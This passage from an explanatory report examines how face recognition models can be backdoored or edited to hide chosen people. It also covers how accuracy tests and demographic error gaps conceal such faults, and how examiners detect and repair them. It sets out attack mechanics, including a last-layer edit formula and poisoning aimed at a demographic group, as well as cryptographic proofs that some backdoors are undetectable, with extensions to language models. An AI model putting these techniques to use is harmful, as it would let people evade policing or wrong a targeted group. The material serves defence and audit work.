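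Now suppose the trigger dominates and his new embedding is (0.99, 0.14, 0). His similarity to the watchlist photograph falls to 0.14 and there is no alert. The impersonation success rate could be 100% in both cases, although the trigger hides him only in the second. To tell which case applies, a researcher would have to compare each person's triggered image with ordinary photographs of the same person. The survival rates come from a different set of pairs.

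The closest direct evidence comes from the classifier that Pasquini and Böhme tested. Its accuracy was about 75% on ordinary pictures and 10% on pictures with the exact trigger, so the trigger stopped it from recognising most people. But a classifier gives only one name, so the attacker's chosen name replaces the right one. A watchlist search can match the same face to two entries, so hiding from one is harder than this result suggests.

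Misplaced landmarks might hide people more reliably, because they distort the whole face before it reaches the extractor, while the watchlist photograph is properly aligned. This seems likely from the way extractors work, but the survival rates can't confirm it because they cover only pairs in which both faces carry the trigger.

A detector that ignored anyone with a trigger would hide them most completely. Le Roux and colleagues cite earlier research on backdoors that make general object detectors miss objects. The two detector faults they tested invent faces or misplace landmarks, so their results don't show how reliably a face detector could learn to miss somebody. An altered extractor still produces an embedding that an operator can store and examine later. But if the detector reports no face, the system has nothing to store, so a later search of its saved faces would miss the person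 even with a clean extractor. The person would still be visible in the original video, if anyone had kept it.

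## What accuracy averages hide, and how groups can be harmed

Buyers usually judge a face recognition system by its accuracy figures, and most of the alterations described so far barely change them. An average over thousands of people can stay the same when the system stops recognising one of them. It can also hide smaller losses of accuracy among people who look like the target, or across an ethnic group. Error rates already differ between groups in systems with no known tampering, so a deliberate difference would be hard to detect.

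### One person among thousands

Suppose a tester compares two photographs of each of 10,000 people, and the system misses 1% of the pairs. Someone then alters the model so that it never recognises one of these people, a woman it used to match. The number of misses rises from 100 to 101, and the false non-match rate from 1% to 1.01%. If the tester drew a different 10,000 people, chance alone would typically change the rate by

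√(0.01 × 0.99 / 10,000) ≈ 0.001

or about 0.1 percentage points. This sampling error is ten times the effect of the alteration.

The woman probably won't be in the test. If the tester picks 10,000 people at random from a country of 50 million, the chance of including her is 1 in 5,000. A bigger test is more likely to include her, but her result counts for even less in the average. With a million people, she has a 1 in 50 chance of being included, and her failure would add one miss to about 10,000 others, a total that would vary by about 100 between samples anyway.

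By the same arithmetic, someone could hide many people before the average clearly showed it. In the test of 10,000 people, about 20 extra misses would equal twice the sampling error. That corresponds to 0.2% of the population, or 100,000 people in a country of 50 million.

Zehavi and colleagues deliberately kept the targets out of their accuracy figures. When they chose targets at random, they excluded anyone who appeared in the LFW test, which draws its 6,000 pairs from 5,749 people. This is the right way to measure harm to everyone else, but it means the accuracy figure could not have shown the model's failure on the targets.

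Official tests of police software use far fewer people. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a report by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, describes a test of Cognitec's software on photographs of 401 volunteers. The volunteers came from acting agencies and the police cadets, so they are unlikely to include a fugitive. The institute used the same volunteers to test products from NEC, Idemia and Corsight.

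A face recognition system can make no mistakes in a test and still fail to recognise many people. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), the software made no mistakes over a range of thresholds. But if 401 randomly chosen people produce no failures, we can be 95% confident only that the system fails for less than about 0.74% of the population. In a country of 50 million, that is up to 370,000 people. The volunteers weren't a random sample, so the true uncertainty is larger.

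The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) came closer to checking individuals. Each volunteer walked past police cameras in London or Cardiff about ten times, and the testers calculated a personal hit rate, the share of walks on which the system recognised that person, but published only group averages. The overall hit rate was 89.3%, with a standard error (the expected size of the sampling error) of 0.9 percentage points. With 401 people, this implies that personal hit rates typically differed from the average by about 18 points. Chance would account for only about 10 points over ten walks, so some people must have been much harder for the system to recognise than others. Sunhats and sunglasses could explain part of this, since the days were bright and the volunteers could wear what they liked.

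If one volunteer's hit rate had dropped from the average to zero, the overall rate would have fallen by 0.22 points, a quarter of its standard error. If that volunteer had been one of the 45 Asian men, the smallest of the six main groups, the group's rate would have fallen by about two points, still less than its standard error of 2.4.

The false alerts in the same test show how poorly an average can describe individuals. At the threshold that some police deployments have used, the system gave seven false alerts, all for three people. The published false alert rate for Black women was 0.83%. The 60 women in this group made about 600 walks in total, so the rate corresponds to five alerts. All five were for one woman, whom the system mistook for somebody on the watchlist on about half her walks.

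### People who resemble the target

Hiding one person with the last-layer edit also affects people whose embeddings point partly in the removed direction. After the edit, the similarity of two images is (s − b²) / (1 − b²), where s is their old similarity and b is the size of each image's component along that direction. The figures below are calculated from this formula, and nobody has measured them on a real network.

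Suppose two photographs of a man have a similarity of 0.7. If he doesn't look like the target, b is about 0.04 and the edit hardly changes the similarity. If he looks a lot like the target, b might be 0.5, and the similarity falls to 0.45 / 0.75, or 0.6.

That is still well above *City Sentinel*'s threshold of 0.35, so good photographs of him would match, but poor ones might not. A blurred street image that used to score 0.45 against his passport photograph would now score 0.27. Two images of him now match only if their similarity before the edit was at least 0.51. If he is on a watchlist himself, the system will miss him more often, though whoever made the edit may never have heard of him.

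Identical twins are the extreme case. The volunteers included one pair, and the National Physical Laboratory found that their scores when compared with each other were in the range typical of two photographs of the same person, although Cognitec's software never picked the wrong twin. An edit that hid one twin would almost certainly hide the other.

Removing several directions does more damage. If the directions are at right angles to each other, the squares of the components add up:

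s′ = (s − B) / (1 − B), where B = b₁² + b₂² + …

If ten directions are removed and a person has a component of 0.2 along each, B is 0.4, and a similarity of 0.7 falls to 0.3 / 0.6, or 0.5. For a randomly placed person, B is only about 0.02 and the similarity stays at 0.69. Ten edits can therefore barely change most people's scores but noticeably lower those of anyone who looks a little like all ten targets.

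Edits aimed at several members of one group could harm other members in this way. If someone hides ten young women of the same ethnic background, another woman from that background is likely to have a larger component along each removed direction than a random stranger would, because networks tend to place similar-looking people closer together. In the Cognitec test, most of the wrong candidates came from the same demographic group as the person in the probe.

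However, 0.5 is close to a worst case. If the ten women also resemble each other, their directions overlap, and later edits partly repeat earlier ones. With a similarity of 0.2 between any two of the ten directions, B is about 0.14 and the other woman's score falls only to 0.65. Under these assumptions, B cannot exceed 0.2, however many women from the group the attacker hides.

The edits also lower the network's similarity scores between different members of the group. In the overlapping case, a score of 0.2 between two women would drop to about 0.07. The group's false match rate would fall while its false non-match rate rose. A tester who worried mainly about false alerts could conclude that the altered model was fairer than the original.

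Zehavi and colleagues didn't break down benign accuracy by demographic group, so their results can't show whether the added mistakes fell mostly on one group. The ten celebrities they hid in one network were all white. Together, the ten edits caused about 29 more mistakes in LFW's 6,000 pairs, which lowered average accuracy by about half a percentage point. If all 29 mistakes had fallen on a group that supplied 600 of the pairs, that group's accuracy would have dropped by almost five points, and the published average would be the same.

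### How much error rates already differ

NIST reported in 2019 that most face recognition algorithms it had tested had error rates that differed between demographic groups. It still publishes comparisons between groups, and its *FRTE Demographics* explains the method. To measure false matches, NIST compares good portraits of different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth, using a threshold that gives three false matches per 100,000 comparisons overall. It calculates the false match rate for each of 50 such groups and reports the highest rate divided by the lowest.

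To measure false non-matches, NIST compares medium-quality photographs from airport immigration desks with good portraits, using a threshold set at one false match in 100,000. It publishes the results by region of birth. The false match figures use different pictures and a looser threshold, so a buyer can't combine the two sets to see how one setting would treat a particular group.

Verihubs, an identity verification company, cites an example from a 2022 NIST report of how much false match rates can differ between groups. At a threshold that gave one false match in 25,000 for Polish men aged 35 to 50, the rate for Nigerian women aged 65 and over was about one in 35, or some 700 times as high.

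Ratios can also make small differences sound large. *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, published by the Security Industry Association, a trade body, cites a case in which Black women had ten times the false match rate of white men, but the rate was still only 0.1%. This point is reasonable for a phone or a passport gate, which makes one comparison, but much weaker for a search, which compares each probe with a whole gallery. NIST warns that searching magnifies these effects when both the gallery and the people being searched for include the affected group.

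The UK tests are more useful for judging police systems because they report both error types for each group at the same threshold. UK forces use Cognitec's software to search the Police National Database, which holds custody photographs. The Home Office chose Idemia's algorithm for a new national matching service, and Corsight's software searches live video. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of searches that missed an enrolled person, then the percentage of searches for people not enrolled that returned a false match. The gallery held about 180,000 images. Each supplier has its own threshold scale.

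| Software and threshold | Everyone | Asian | Black | White | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitec, 0.9 | 8.1 / 0 | 2.1 / 0 | 13.1 / 0 | 8.7 / 0 | 9.9 / 0 |
| Cognitec, 0.8 | 1.0 / 2.7 | 0.6 / 4.0 | 0.8 / 5.5 | 1.3 / 0.04 | 0.6 / 9.9 |
| Idemia, 7727 | 5.0 / 0 | 2.6 / 0 | 7.5 / 0 | 4.8 / 0 | 9.8 / 0 |
| Idemia, 3500 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Idemia, 2010 | 0 / 5.0 | 0 / 6.3 | 0 / 6.6 | 0 / 3.5 | 0 / 9.1 |
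| Corsight, 55 | 10.7 / 0.17 | 9.3 / 0.10 | 9.2 / 0.54 | 12.4 / 0 | 12.2 / 0.83 |
| Corsight, 40 | 4.6 / 2.9 | 4.4 / 3.3 | 2.6 / 7.0 | 5.8 / 0.3 | 3.6 / 10.2 |

Changing the threshold can change which group is worst affected. At 0.8, Cognitec's software wrongly matched Black women in 9.9% of searches and Black men in 0.4%. At 0.9, the false matches disappeared, but the software missed Black men 17.0% of the time and Black women 9.9%, a difference that narrowly fell short of statistical significance. With no threshold, it put the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches, so an investigator reading a ranked list would have seen hardly any difference in misses between the groups.

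Idemia's software made no errors for any group at thresholds between 3052 and 3981. But the test pictures were good, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, compared with five in the blurred mugshots that Pangelinan and colleagues used. The National Physical Laboratory notes that scores shift with image quality and that an operator may have to adjust the threshold. That error-free range could shrink or disappear with stills from a shop's security camera.

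The National Physical Laboratory considers Corsight's software equitable at a threshold of 55, because none of the differences between groups were statistically significant. This is weak evidence for false alerts, because there were only seven, too few to reveal anything but a very large difference. At a threshold of 40, ethnic groups differed significantly in both missed matches and false alerts. The system missed Black volunteers less often than white volunteers but gave many more false alerts for them.

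A smaller watchlist produces fewer false alerts. The testers expected a list of 18,000 people to produce a tenth as many as their list of 180,000. At a threshold of 50, the rate for Black women would still be 0.27%, above the 0.1% limit that UK police guidance suggests, so the testers judged the system not equitable at that setting. They judged it equitable with a watchlist of 1,800. A claim that a system is fair is therefore incomplete unless it states the threshold and the watchlist size.

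### Causes that involve no tampering

According to NIST, missed matches depend strongly on image quality. Poor lighting hides detail in dark skin, and too much light hides detail in fair skin. If nobody adjusts the camera for very tall or very short people, it photographs their faces at an angle.

False match rates differ between groups even when the photos are excellent. NIST attributes false matches mainly to similar facial anatomy, and says a network may also give one group higher similarity scores because its training set included too few people from that group. A single threshold then lets through more false matches for that group.

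The Cognitec results only partly fit this explanation. Asian volunteers had many false matches at 0.8 and few misses at 0.9, as though the network scored every pair of their photographs a little too high. Black men had the opposite pattern. Giving each of these groups its own threshold would even out much of the difference. It would help Black women less, because the network was worse at telling them apart. They had false matches in almost 10% of searches at 0.8 and misses in almost 10% at 0.9.

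Hit rates can vary more between test locations and days than between demographic groups. Corsight's hit rate ranged from 84.2% on Oxford Street on 7 July 2022 to 93.3% at Piccadilly Circus three weeks later, a difference of about nine percentage points. The rates for Asian, Black and white volunteers differed by only about three. More Black volunteers attended on the second date than on the others, so their higher hit rate may partly reflect where they were tested.

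Who gets wrongly matched also depends on whom the police search for. At a threshold of 0.7 and with equal numbers of probes from each group, Black women made up 37% of the people whom Cognitec's software wrongly ranked first. When the National Physical Laboratory kept the same model but weighted the probes to match arrest numbers, Black women's share fell to 9% and white men's rose from 4% to 29%. *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), an article by the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, lists the make-up of the watchlist as a possible source of bias, along with the technology's design and training data.

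Sometimes the software is just old. Cognitec released the tested version, 5.5, in 2020, and Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that the company had since reached version 5.9. A NIST presentation that charts one developer's progress from 2017 to 2026 lists using a legacy algorithm as a risk.

### Poisoning a model against one group

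Someone could also create a difference between groups on purpose by changing the training data. *Fragile Giants* (2024), a general study of such attacks, places them between attacks that make a model worse for everybody and attacks on particular test cases. The attacker chooses a subgroup and changes the labels of its training examples, so the model learns wrong answers for that subgroup. The subgroup can be defined by characteristics that mean something to people, such as age and ethnicity, or by which examples the model treats as similar. The second approach does more damage, but *Fragile Giants* argues that the first is closer to what a real attacker would want.

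*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) tested this on UTKFace, a collection of face photographs labelled by age, sex and ethnicity. The easiest subgroup to attack was people over 60 labelled Latino or Middle Eastern, for whom the model's accuracy fell from 100% to 60%. For white people aged 30 to 45, it fell by 15.2%. The round figures suggest that the older group had few test images, so the size of its drop is uncertain.

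The model received only the pixels, without anyone's age or ethnicity. It must have picked up visible features that correlate with those characteristics, or the attack could not have harmed one subgroup so much more than another. In the same study, poisoning a model trained on census records reduced its accuracy for Black women who had finished high school from 91.4% to 76.7%. That model used no photographs, so the result can't be used to predict how a face model would behave.

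Even the UTKFace result comes from a closed-set classifier. Backdoors in such classifiers often failed when Voth and colleagues tested them on open-set recognition, so a 40-point loss in a classifier doesn't imply that a watchlist would miss 40% more of the group. The result does make it plausible that a backdoor could cause a watchlist to miss more of the group, because recognition networks also place people from the same group near each other.

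False matches and misses would suit different attackers. A government that wanted a pretext to stop members of a minority would want more false matches. Someone protecting a criminal network whose members share an ethnic background might want more misses, but a fault that broad would also stop thousands of uninvolved people from using passport gates, and they would complain. Hiding only the network's members would attract far less attention.

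Breaking results down by group makes this kind of fault much easier to see, if the tester uses the right groups. The UK tests put people of Indian, Pakistani, Bangladeshi and other Asian backgrounds into one group of 98. If a fault made Corsight's software miss just ten of them on an extra 30% of their walks, the group's hit rate would fall by about three points, less than twice its standard error of 1.7. NIST uses country of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity in its search tests, so those tests could miss a fault that affected one ethnic group in a mixed country.

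### Telling bias from sabotage

A gap in error rates between groups is poor evidence of sabotage because many untampered models have one too. Suppose, for illustration, that one model in 1,000 has been sabotaged against a group, and that a gap appears in every sabotaged model and in 80% of the others. Finding a gap then raises the chance that a model is sabotaged only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 800.

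A sudden change is more informative. If a new version of a model misses one group far more often than the old version did, on the same photographs and at the same false match rate, somebody should have to explain why. The cause may well be innocent, since retraining without tampering also shifts error rates, but poor lighting is not a good explanation when the photographs are the same.

Known bias could also hide sabotage, because people who already have an explanation for a gap have less reason to look for another. Cognitec's hit rate for Black men at a threshold of 0.9 was 83.0%, with a standard error of 2.9 points. If a second test with different volunteers gave 77%, chance alone could produce the difference, and anyone who had read the first report would expect a low figure. Repeating the test with the same volunteers and photographs could detect a much smaller change.

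The history of the Police National Database shows how long a known accuracy gap can last without outside scrutiny. According to a government statement in Parallel Parliament's *Police*, ministers first learned of the bias in the Cognitec software in October 2024. The regulator heard about it more than a year later. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner said it was disappointing that nobody had told the regulator earlier, despite regular meetings with the Home Office and police bodies. Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces complained that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects, and successfully pressed to keep using a system they knew was biased.

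The gap remained in November 2026, when the police inspectorate found that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). Nothing in this history points to sabotage, and old software and a preference for longer lists of suspects explain it well enough. But a deliberate fault that produced the same figures might have lasted just as long.

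People worried about bias also focus mainly on false matches, with good reason, because these can lead police to stop or arrest innocent people. The National Physical Laboratory says that false alerts generally matter more than missed identifications to the people affected. But someone who bribes an engineer to hide them wants the system to miss them. An agency that sets its threshold by looking only at false alerts could approve a model that had become much worse at finding some people on its watchlist.

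The usual remedy for bias is to install a newer model, which gives anyone with access to the supplier's build system a chance to tamper with the model. The agency expects error rates to change and hopes they will change most for the groups that had poor results before. Repeating the old test would show whether results for those groups have improved on average, but it would not reveal a fault that affects only someone outside the 401 volunteers.

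## Finding and removing a hidden fault

If someone has altered a model to miss one person, a standard accuracy test will probably not include that person. A more targeted examination can find the fault, but which methods an examiner can use depends on their access. Some examiners can only submit photographs and read the results, while others have the model's weights, the training data or a second model for comparison.

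### Testing a named person

Suppose a police force suspects that someone has altered its model to hide a particular man. The examiner collects six photographs of him from six separate occasions, arranges them in three pairs and asks the system to compare each pair. If the system normally misses 5% of true pairs, the probability that it misses all three by bad luck is

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 1/8,000

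Zehavi and colleagues measured a 97.41% success rate for their last-layer edit. At that rate, an altered model would miss all three pairs about 92% of the time, so three misses would be strong evidence that the model had been altered.

The photographs have to come from separate occasions because altered models still match near-identical frames. Three photographs could also make three pairs, but each would appear in two pairs, so one bad photograph could cause two failures.

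The 5% figure is an average, and some people are much harder to recognise than others. If the man has aged a lot, an untampered system might miss 30% of his pairs, and would then miss all three about once in 37 tries. Running the same pairs through an unrelated model helps to rule this out. If that model matches them easily, the photographs probably didn't cause the misses.

Similarity scores give the examiner more information than a yes-or-no result. Ordinary misses often fall just below the threshold, whereas the last-layer edit can lower a person's scores to those of strangers. Retraining may leave more matches. With one method Öztürk and colleagues tested, 12.8% of pairs of new photographs still matched, so three pairs in a row would all fail only about two-thirds of the time. Counting failures over 20 pairs would be better than requiring an unbroken run.

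All this works only if the examiner suspects the right person. In a country of 50 million people, about 6,250 would fail the three-pair test by chance, and the examiner would need six photographs of everybody. A watchlist is much shorter. An agency that tested 10,000 people on its watchlist would expect one or two to fail by chance, and could check them with more photographs. It could also test new entries as it added them, although the test doesn't work for someone with only one photograph on file.

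Finding two people whom the model confuses is harder, because the examiner has to guess both. A list of 10,000 people contains almost 50 million pairs. To find a trigger, the examiner has to guess what the person will wear or hold.

### Inspecting the weights

An examiner who has the file of weights should first compare it with a trusted original, which doesn't require understanding the network. A program can usually calculate each file's hash in seconds. The hash is a short string of characters that depends on every part of the file, so changing one weight gives a completely different hash. With a modern hash function, nobody knows a practical way to alter the file without changing its hash.

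A supplier can also sign the hash with a secret key, which lets the agency check who issued the file. With the hash and signature, the agency can detect changes made after signing, such as an intruder's edit on its server, but not poisoned training data or weights altered before the supplier signed the file. The agency should run the check from a separate machine, since an intruder with administrator rights could make the server report the expected hash.

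A different hash doesn't prove tampering, because a legitimate upgrade also changes the hash, as does converting the file to run on different hardware. When the hashes differ, the examiner has to look at the weights.

Zehavi and colleagues describe a test for their last-layer edit that needs no original. The last layer is a matrix W, and its rank is the number of independent directions its output can take. In FaceNet, the matrix has 512 rows and 1,792 columns. Training is noisy, so no row is likely to be an exact combination of the others, and the rank should be 512. If x is the direction that the edit removes, scaled to length 1, the new matrix is

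W₁ = W₀ − x (xᵀW₀)

where xᵀW₀ is the mixture of rows that produces the output along x. Multiplying W₁ by xᵀ gives zero, which means that a fixed mixture of its rows now cancels exactly. One row can be calculated from the others, and the rank drops to 511.

A smaller matrix shows the same effect. If its rows are (1, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 2), removing the direction (0.6, 0.8) changes them to (0.64, 0.8, −0.96) and (−0.48, −0.6, 0.72). The second row is now −0.75 times the first, so the rank has fallen from 2 to 1. Hiding ten people in FaceNet should reduce its rank to 502.

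Standard software can find the missing rank by calculating the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches each independent direction. A value at or extremely close to zero means that a direction is missing. Zehavi and colleagues found that the other singular values barely changed, so an examiner who looked only at the overall distribution could miss the edit. They also built a variant that passes this test, so full rank doesn't prove that a model is free of tampering.

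An examiner who has the original model can subtract its last layer from the suspect model's. After the basic edit, the difference is −x (xᵀW₀), a matrix whose rows are all multiples of the same row. Ordinary fine-tuning on thousands of faces usually changes the matrix in many independent ways. But some efficient fine-tuning methods are designed to make simple changes, so the pattern is a good reason to question the supplier but doesn't prove sabotage.

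The missing direction, x, could reveal whom the edit hides, because in the original network it points along the centre of that person's cone. If x accounts for 70% of the squared length of a woman's embeddings, as in the earlier examples, their similarity to x is about 0.84, while a typical stranger's is about 0.04. The examiner could search a gallery of the original network's embeddings for those close to x. This follows from the geometry but would need testing on a real network.

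Finding other backdoors requires a statistical comparison. Unnervik and Marcel (2022), in *An anomaly detection approach for backdoored neural networks*, fine-tuned 30 clean copies of FaceNet and 22 backdoored ones. They built a statistical model of normal last-layer weights from 18 of the clean copies, then scored how well the weights of the other 12 clean copies and all the backdoored ones fitted that model. The scores separated the two groups perfectly.

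This result is encouraging but comes from a small and favourable test. All the networks started from the same pretrained weights, and the backdoors were digital triggers that let one person pass as another. A cut-off existed that perfectly separated the clean networks from the backdoored ones, but an examiner would have to choose one in advance. Even with no false alarms among 12 clean networks, the actual false alarm rate could be as high as 22%. The method also needs clean training data and enough computing power to train many reference networks, and the examiner may not know which layer to inspect.

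### Comparing two models

Someone who has two models but doesn't fully trust either can look for images on which the models disagree. The models' embeddings can't be compared directly, because each network arranges faces in its own way. But earlier research found that a fairly simple calculation can convert one face network's embeddings into a good approximation of another's.

Unnervik, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues (2024), in *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection*, used this to build a check that runs while the system is in use. Both networks receive the same image. A translator then converts the first network's embedding, e, into the second network's space:

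t = We + c

Training adjusts the matrix W and the list of numbers c so that t has a high cosine similarity to the second network's own embedding of the same image. The system flags any new image whose similarity falls below a threshold. Training the translator took about 13,000 unlabelled face photographs and a few seconds on one consumer graphics processor.

Researchers paired backdoored copies of FaceNet with clean copies, with other backdoored copies, and with an InsightFace network that had a different design and was trained on different data. The backdoors let one chosen person pass as another when software added a trigger pattern to the picture. The trigger was either a large checkerboard on the cheek or a small square in the middle of the face.

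The table shows the share of triggered images that the check missed at three false-alarm rates. The false-alarm rate is the share of ordinary images that the check would flag by mistake. The ranges cover both directions of translation.

| Backdoored FaceNet paired with | Trigger | Missed, 0.1% setting | Missed, 1% setting | Missed, 5% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean FaceNet | Large | 14.5–43.3% | 0.6–1.5% | 0% |
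| InsightFace | Large | 75.6–91.3% | 36.6–49.3% | 1.9–12.8% |
| Another backdoored FaceNet | Large | 76.5% | 31.2% | 2.0% |
| Clean FaceNet | Small | 37.0–47.4% | 11.1–13.2% | 4.2–4.4% |
| InsightFace | Small | 77.2–80.0% | 32.4–33.2% | 4.9–6.6% |
| Another backdoored FaceNet | Small | 42.9% | 12.2% | 3.6% |

The 5% setting catches most attacks, but it would also flag about 500 ordinary faces a day at a camera that sees 10,000. The 1% setting would flag about 100, but it missed between a third and a half of the triggered images when the second model was InsightFace. That pairing is the most realistic in the table, because an agency would want models from different sources. The check seems better suited to a passport gate, where an officer can look at flagged travellers, than to a busy street.

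A flagged image doesn't prove that either network has a backdoor. At the 5% setting, pairs of clean networks disagreed on 13% to 31% of images with a trigger pattern, presumably because the pattern covered part of the face. If there is a backdoor, the check doesn't show which network contains it, but the image probably shows the trigger, and the two embeddings point to the two people involved.

In the experiments, the check worked even when both of the paired models had backdoors, as long as the backdoors were different. An attacker would need to put the same backdoor in both models to avoid disagreement. These results don't support the objection by Le Roux and colleagues that at least one model must be known to be clean, although knowing that one is clean helps to identify the bad one.

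Unnervik and colleagues didn't test a model that hides a person in ordinary photographs, but for the last-layer edit, the geometry suggests that it matters a lot which model's embeddings are translated. If the examiner translates the suspect model's embeddings into a clean model's space, the translator can't restore the direction that the edit removed. If 70% of the squared length of a hidden woman's embedding was along that direction, the remainder has a similarity of √0.3, or about 0.55, to her full embedding. The check might well flag her, even though nobody had thought to test her.

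If the examiner instead translates the clean model's embeddings into the altered model's, the translator learns to discard the same direction as the altered model, because doing so helps it match the embeddings of ordinary faces. The two embeddings of the hidden woman then match as well, and the check misses her. An agency worried about hidden people should therefore translate both ways.

### Looking for a trigger

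If a backdoor depends on a trigger, an examiner can try to work out what the trigger looks like. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (Raj, Pal and Arora, 2025) describes a method for networks with a fixed list of names. For each name, a program searches for a pattern that makes the network give that name to many different faces. The pattern is usually a coloured smear that nobody could wear, so the program then searches pictures of hats, sunglasses, false moustaches and other accessories for those most like it. It adds these accessories to clean photographs and measures how often they produce the chosen name.

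They tried this on 50 networks, each trained to respond to one accessory. The top five suggestions included the right kind of object in the right colour for 74% of the networks, compared with 56% when a program tried every object at many positions and sizes. For networks that responded only to two objects together, such as a hat and sunglasses, the figure was 20%. But the suggested combinations fooled those networks 89% of the time on average, so the method can expose a backdoor without identifying the exact trigger.

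The method is much less reliable at deciding whether a network has a backdoor at all. In a test on ten clean and ten backdoored networks, it detected 94% of the backdoored ones but also flagged half the clean ones. If one network in 100 had a backdoor, fewer than 2% of the networks it flagged would have one. Raj and colleagues suggest that the false alarms reveal accidental weaknesses, which an operator might also want to fix.

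A deployed feature extractor has no list of names to check. An examiner could perhaps treat the people in a gallery as possible targets, but this would take a separate search for each person. The method would still miss a hidden person whose ordinary photographs cause the failure, because there is no trigger to reconstruct.

*BackdoorIDS* (2026) describes a check that needs only one suspicious image and the network that produces the embeddings. It covers more and more of the image and measures how the embedding changes. With a backdoored image, the embedding stays almost the same until the trigger is covered, because the trigger dominates it, and then shifts sharply. The check leaves out the last quarter of the process, when so little of the image is visible that the embeddings of clean images shift too. It suits networks that only produce embeddings better than a method that needs names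 does, but it also relies on the backdoor having a trigger.

Someone with the training data can look for the poisoned pictures instead. Kilany and Mahfouz describe CCA-UD, which groups the training pictures by similarity and then tests whether adding a group's typical features to other pictures makes the network misclassify them. It works on several kinds of trigger, and also when the attacker left the labels unchanged.

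Le Roux and colleagues found a simpler defence for developers who train their own extractor. Networks tend to learn triggered faces first, so the researchers removed the ten names that the network learned quickest early in training. In tests on five types of extractor, this reliably removed the poisoned name and stopped the backdoor from forming. It also removed nine unpoisoned names, but accuracy hardly fell because the dataset had thousands of others. The researchers also recommend limiting the number of pictures under any one name, because the attack failed when poisoned pictures were too rare.

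Other researchers use general-purpose AI models to look for triggers in pictures. In *From Detection to Correction*, Wahida, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) used five commercial models to check photographs for anything suspicious, such as a sticker, a strange patch or make-up that looked digitally added. The system flagged a photograph if at least three models detected something suspicious. They tested 100 photographs from each of two face collections, with 10 to 17 poisoned pictures in each set. This method caught every poisoned picture and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the clean ones in one collection and 1.2% in the other.

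Those are good results, but with only ten poisoned pictures in one set, the true miss rate could be as high as 26%. The individual models varied widely. One wrongly flagged almost half the clean pictures in that set and missed three of the ten poisoned ones, while another made no mistakes on either set of faces. Newer models would probably do better, but even they would have no visible reason to flag an ordinary pair of reading glasses. Sending every passer-by's face to the four outside companies that run these models would also be slow and hard to justify on privacy grounds.

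Wahida and colleagues also report correcting every poisoned picture by changing its pixels until a classifier trained only on clean pictures gave the right name. This method has limited practical use because it starts with the true name, which a border officer doesn't know for certain. An agency that had a clean classifier could also use it to recognise people directly.

All these checks look for a trigger, so they can't find the last-layer edit or a model that someone has retrained to forget a person. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) warns that methods that inspect embeddings more generally can depend heavily on the choice of layer and distance measure, and that attackers can design poisoned data to imitate clean embeddings. It recommends combining such methods with checks on the data and the finished model.

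### What the impossibility proofs cover

Some backdoors are impossible to find by testing, under assumptions that most cryptographers accept. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves this for two kinds of examiner and concludes that, under those assumptions, "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". The proof covers only the backdoors that the paper constructs, so other altered face models may still be detectable.

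The first proof covers an examiner who can only submit inputs and see the outputs. An attacker can give any model a hidden check for a valid digital signature concealed in the input. Without the secret key, nobody can produce such a signature in a reasonable time, so the examiner will practically never find an input on which the altered model behaves differently from the original. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes that this result requires only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse. Most modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

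In the second proof, the examiner has a complete description of the model, including its weights, but the result is much narrower. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) explains that it covers specific training methods, mainly random Fourier features, which transforms the input using randomly chosen numbers. An attacker chooses those numbers so that no efficient program can distinguish them from numbers chosen honestly at random. The proof assumes that a mathematical problem called Continuous Learning with Errors is hard to solve.

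The 2024 paper extends the result to a class of neural networks and to language models by using obfuscation, a cryptographic technique that hides how a program works. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* calls these methods inefficient and "far from practical". It studies a stronger form of secrecy, in which clean and backdoored models are so similar statistically that even someone with unlimited computing power couldn't reliably tell them apart.

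None of this makes the fault undetectable in a model that fails to recognise a chosen person in ordinary photographs. A cryptographic key is practically impossible to guess, but a face triggers this fault, so anyone with a few pictures of the right person can set it off. The examiner still has to choose whom to test, but the world's eight billion people are far fewer than the possible cryptographic keys. The proofs also don't show that existing attacks are well hidden. The basic last-layer edit lowers the rank of that layer's weight matrix, which a standard calculation detects almost at once.

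The proofs also assume that the examiner has no trusted copy of the same model. An examiner who had one could compare hashes, which would reveal even a cryptographic backdoor if somebody had added it to the original. The comparison wouldn't help if the company that trained the model had put the backdoor there from the start, so the proofs matter most to an agency that buys a finished model from a supplier it can't check.

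A street camera's lens, image compression and the face alignment step would probably destroy a signature hidden in exact pixel values. Such a signature is a more realistic danger for a service that accepts uploaded digital photographs.

### Repairing or replacing the model

Replacing an altered file with a trusted original is the most reliable repair, because it removes every change made since that version, including any the examiner hasn't found. This takes little work if the agency kept a verified copy. If no trusted version exists, the agency needs another model, and would have to test its accuracy, set a new threshold and compute new embeddings for everyone in the gallery.

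Restoring the original model isn't enough if the gallery still holds embeddings from the altered one. Suppose the original model gives a woman's gallery photograph and a street image of her a similarity of 0.7, all of it from the direction that the edit removed. The altered model's embedding of the gallery photograph has no component in that direction, so its similarity to the restored model's embedding of the street image is still 0. The agency has to process its gallery photographs again with the restored model, and if it kept only the embeddings, it would need new photographs.

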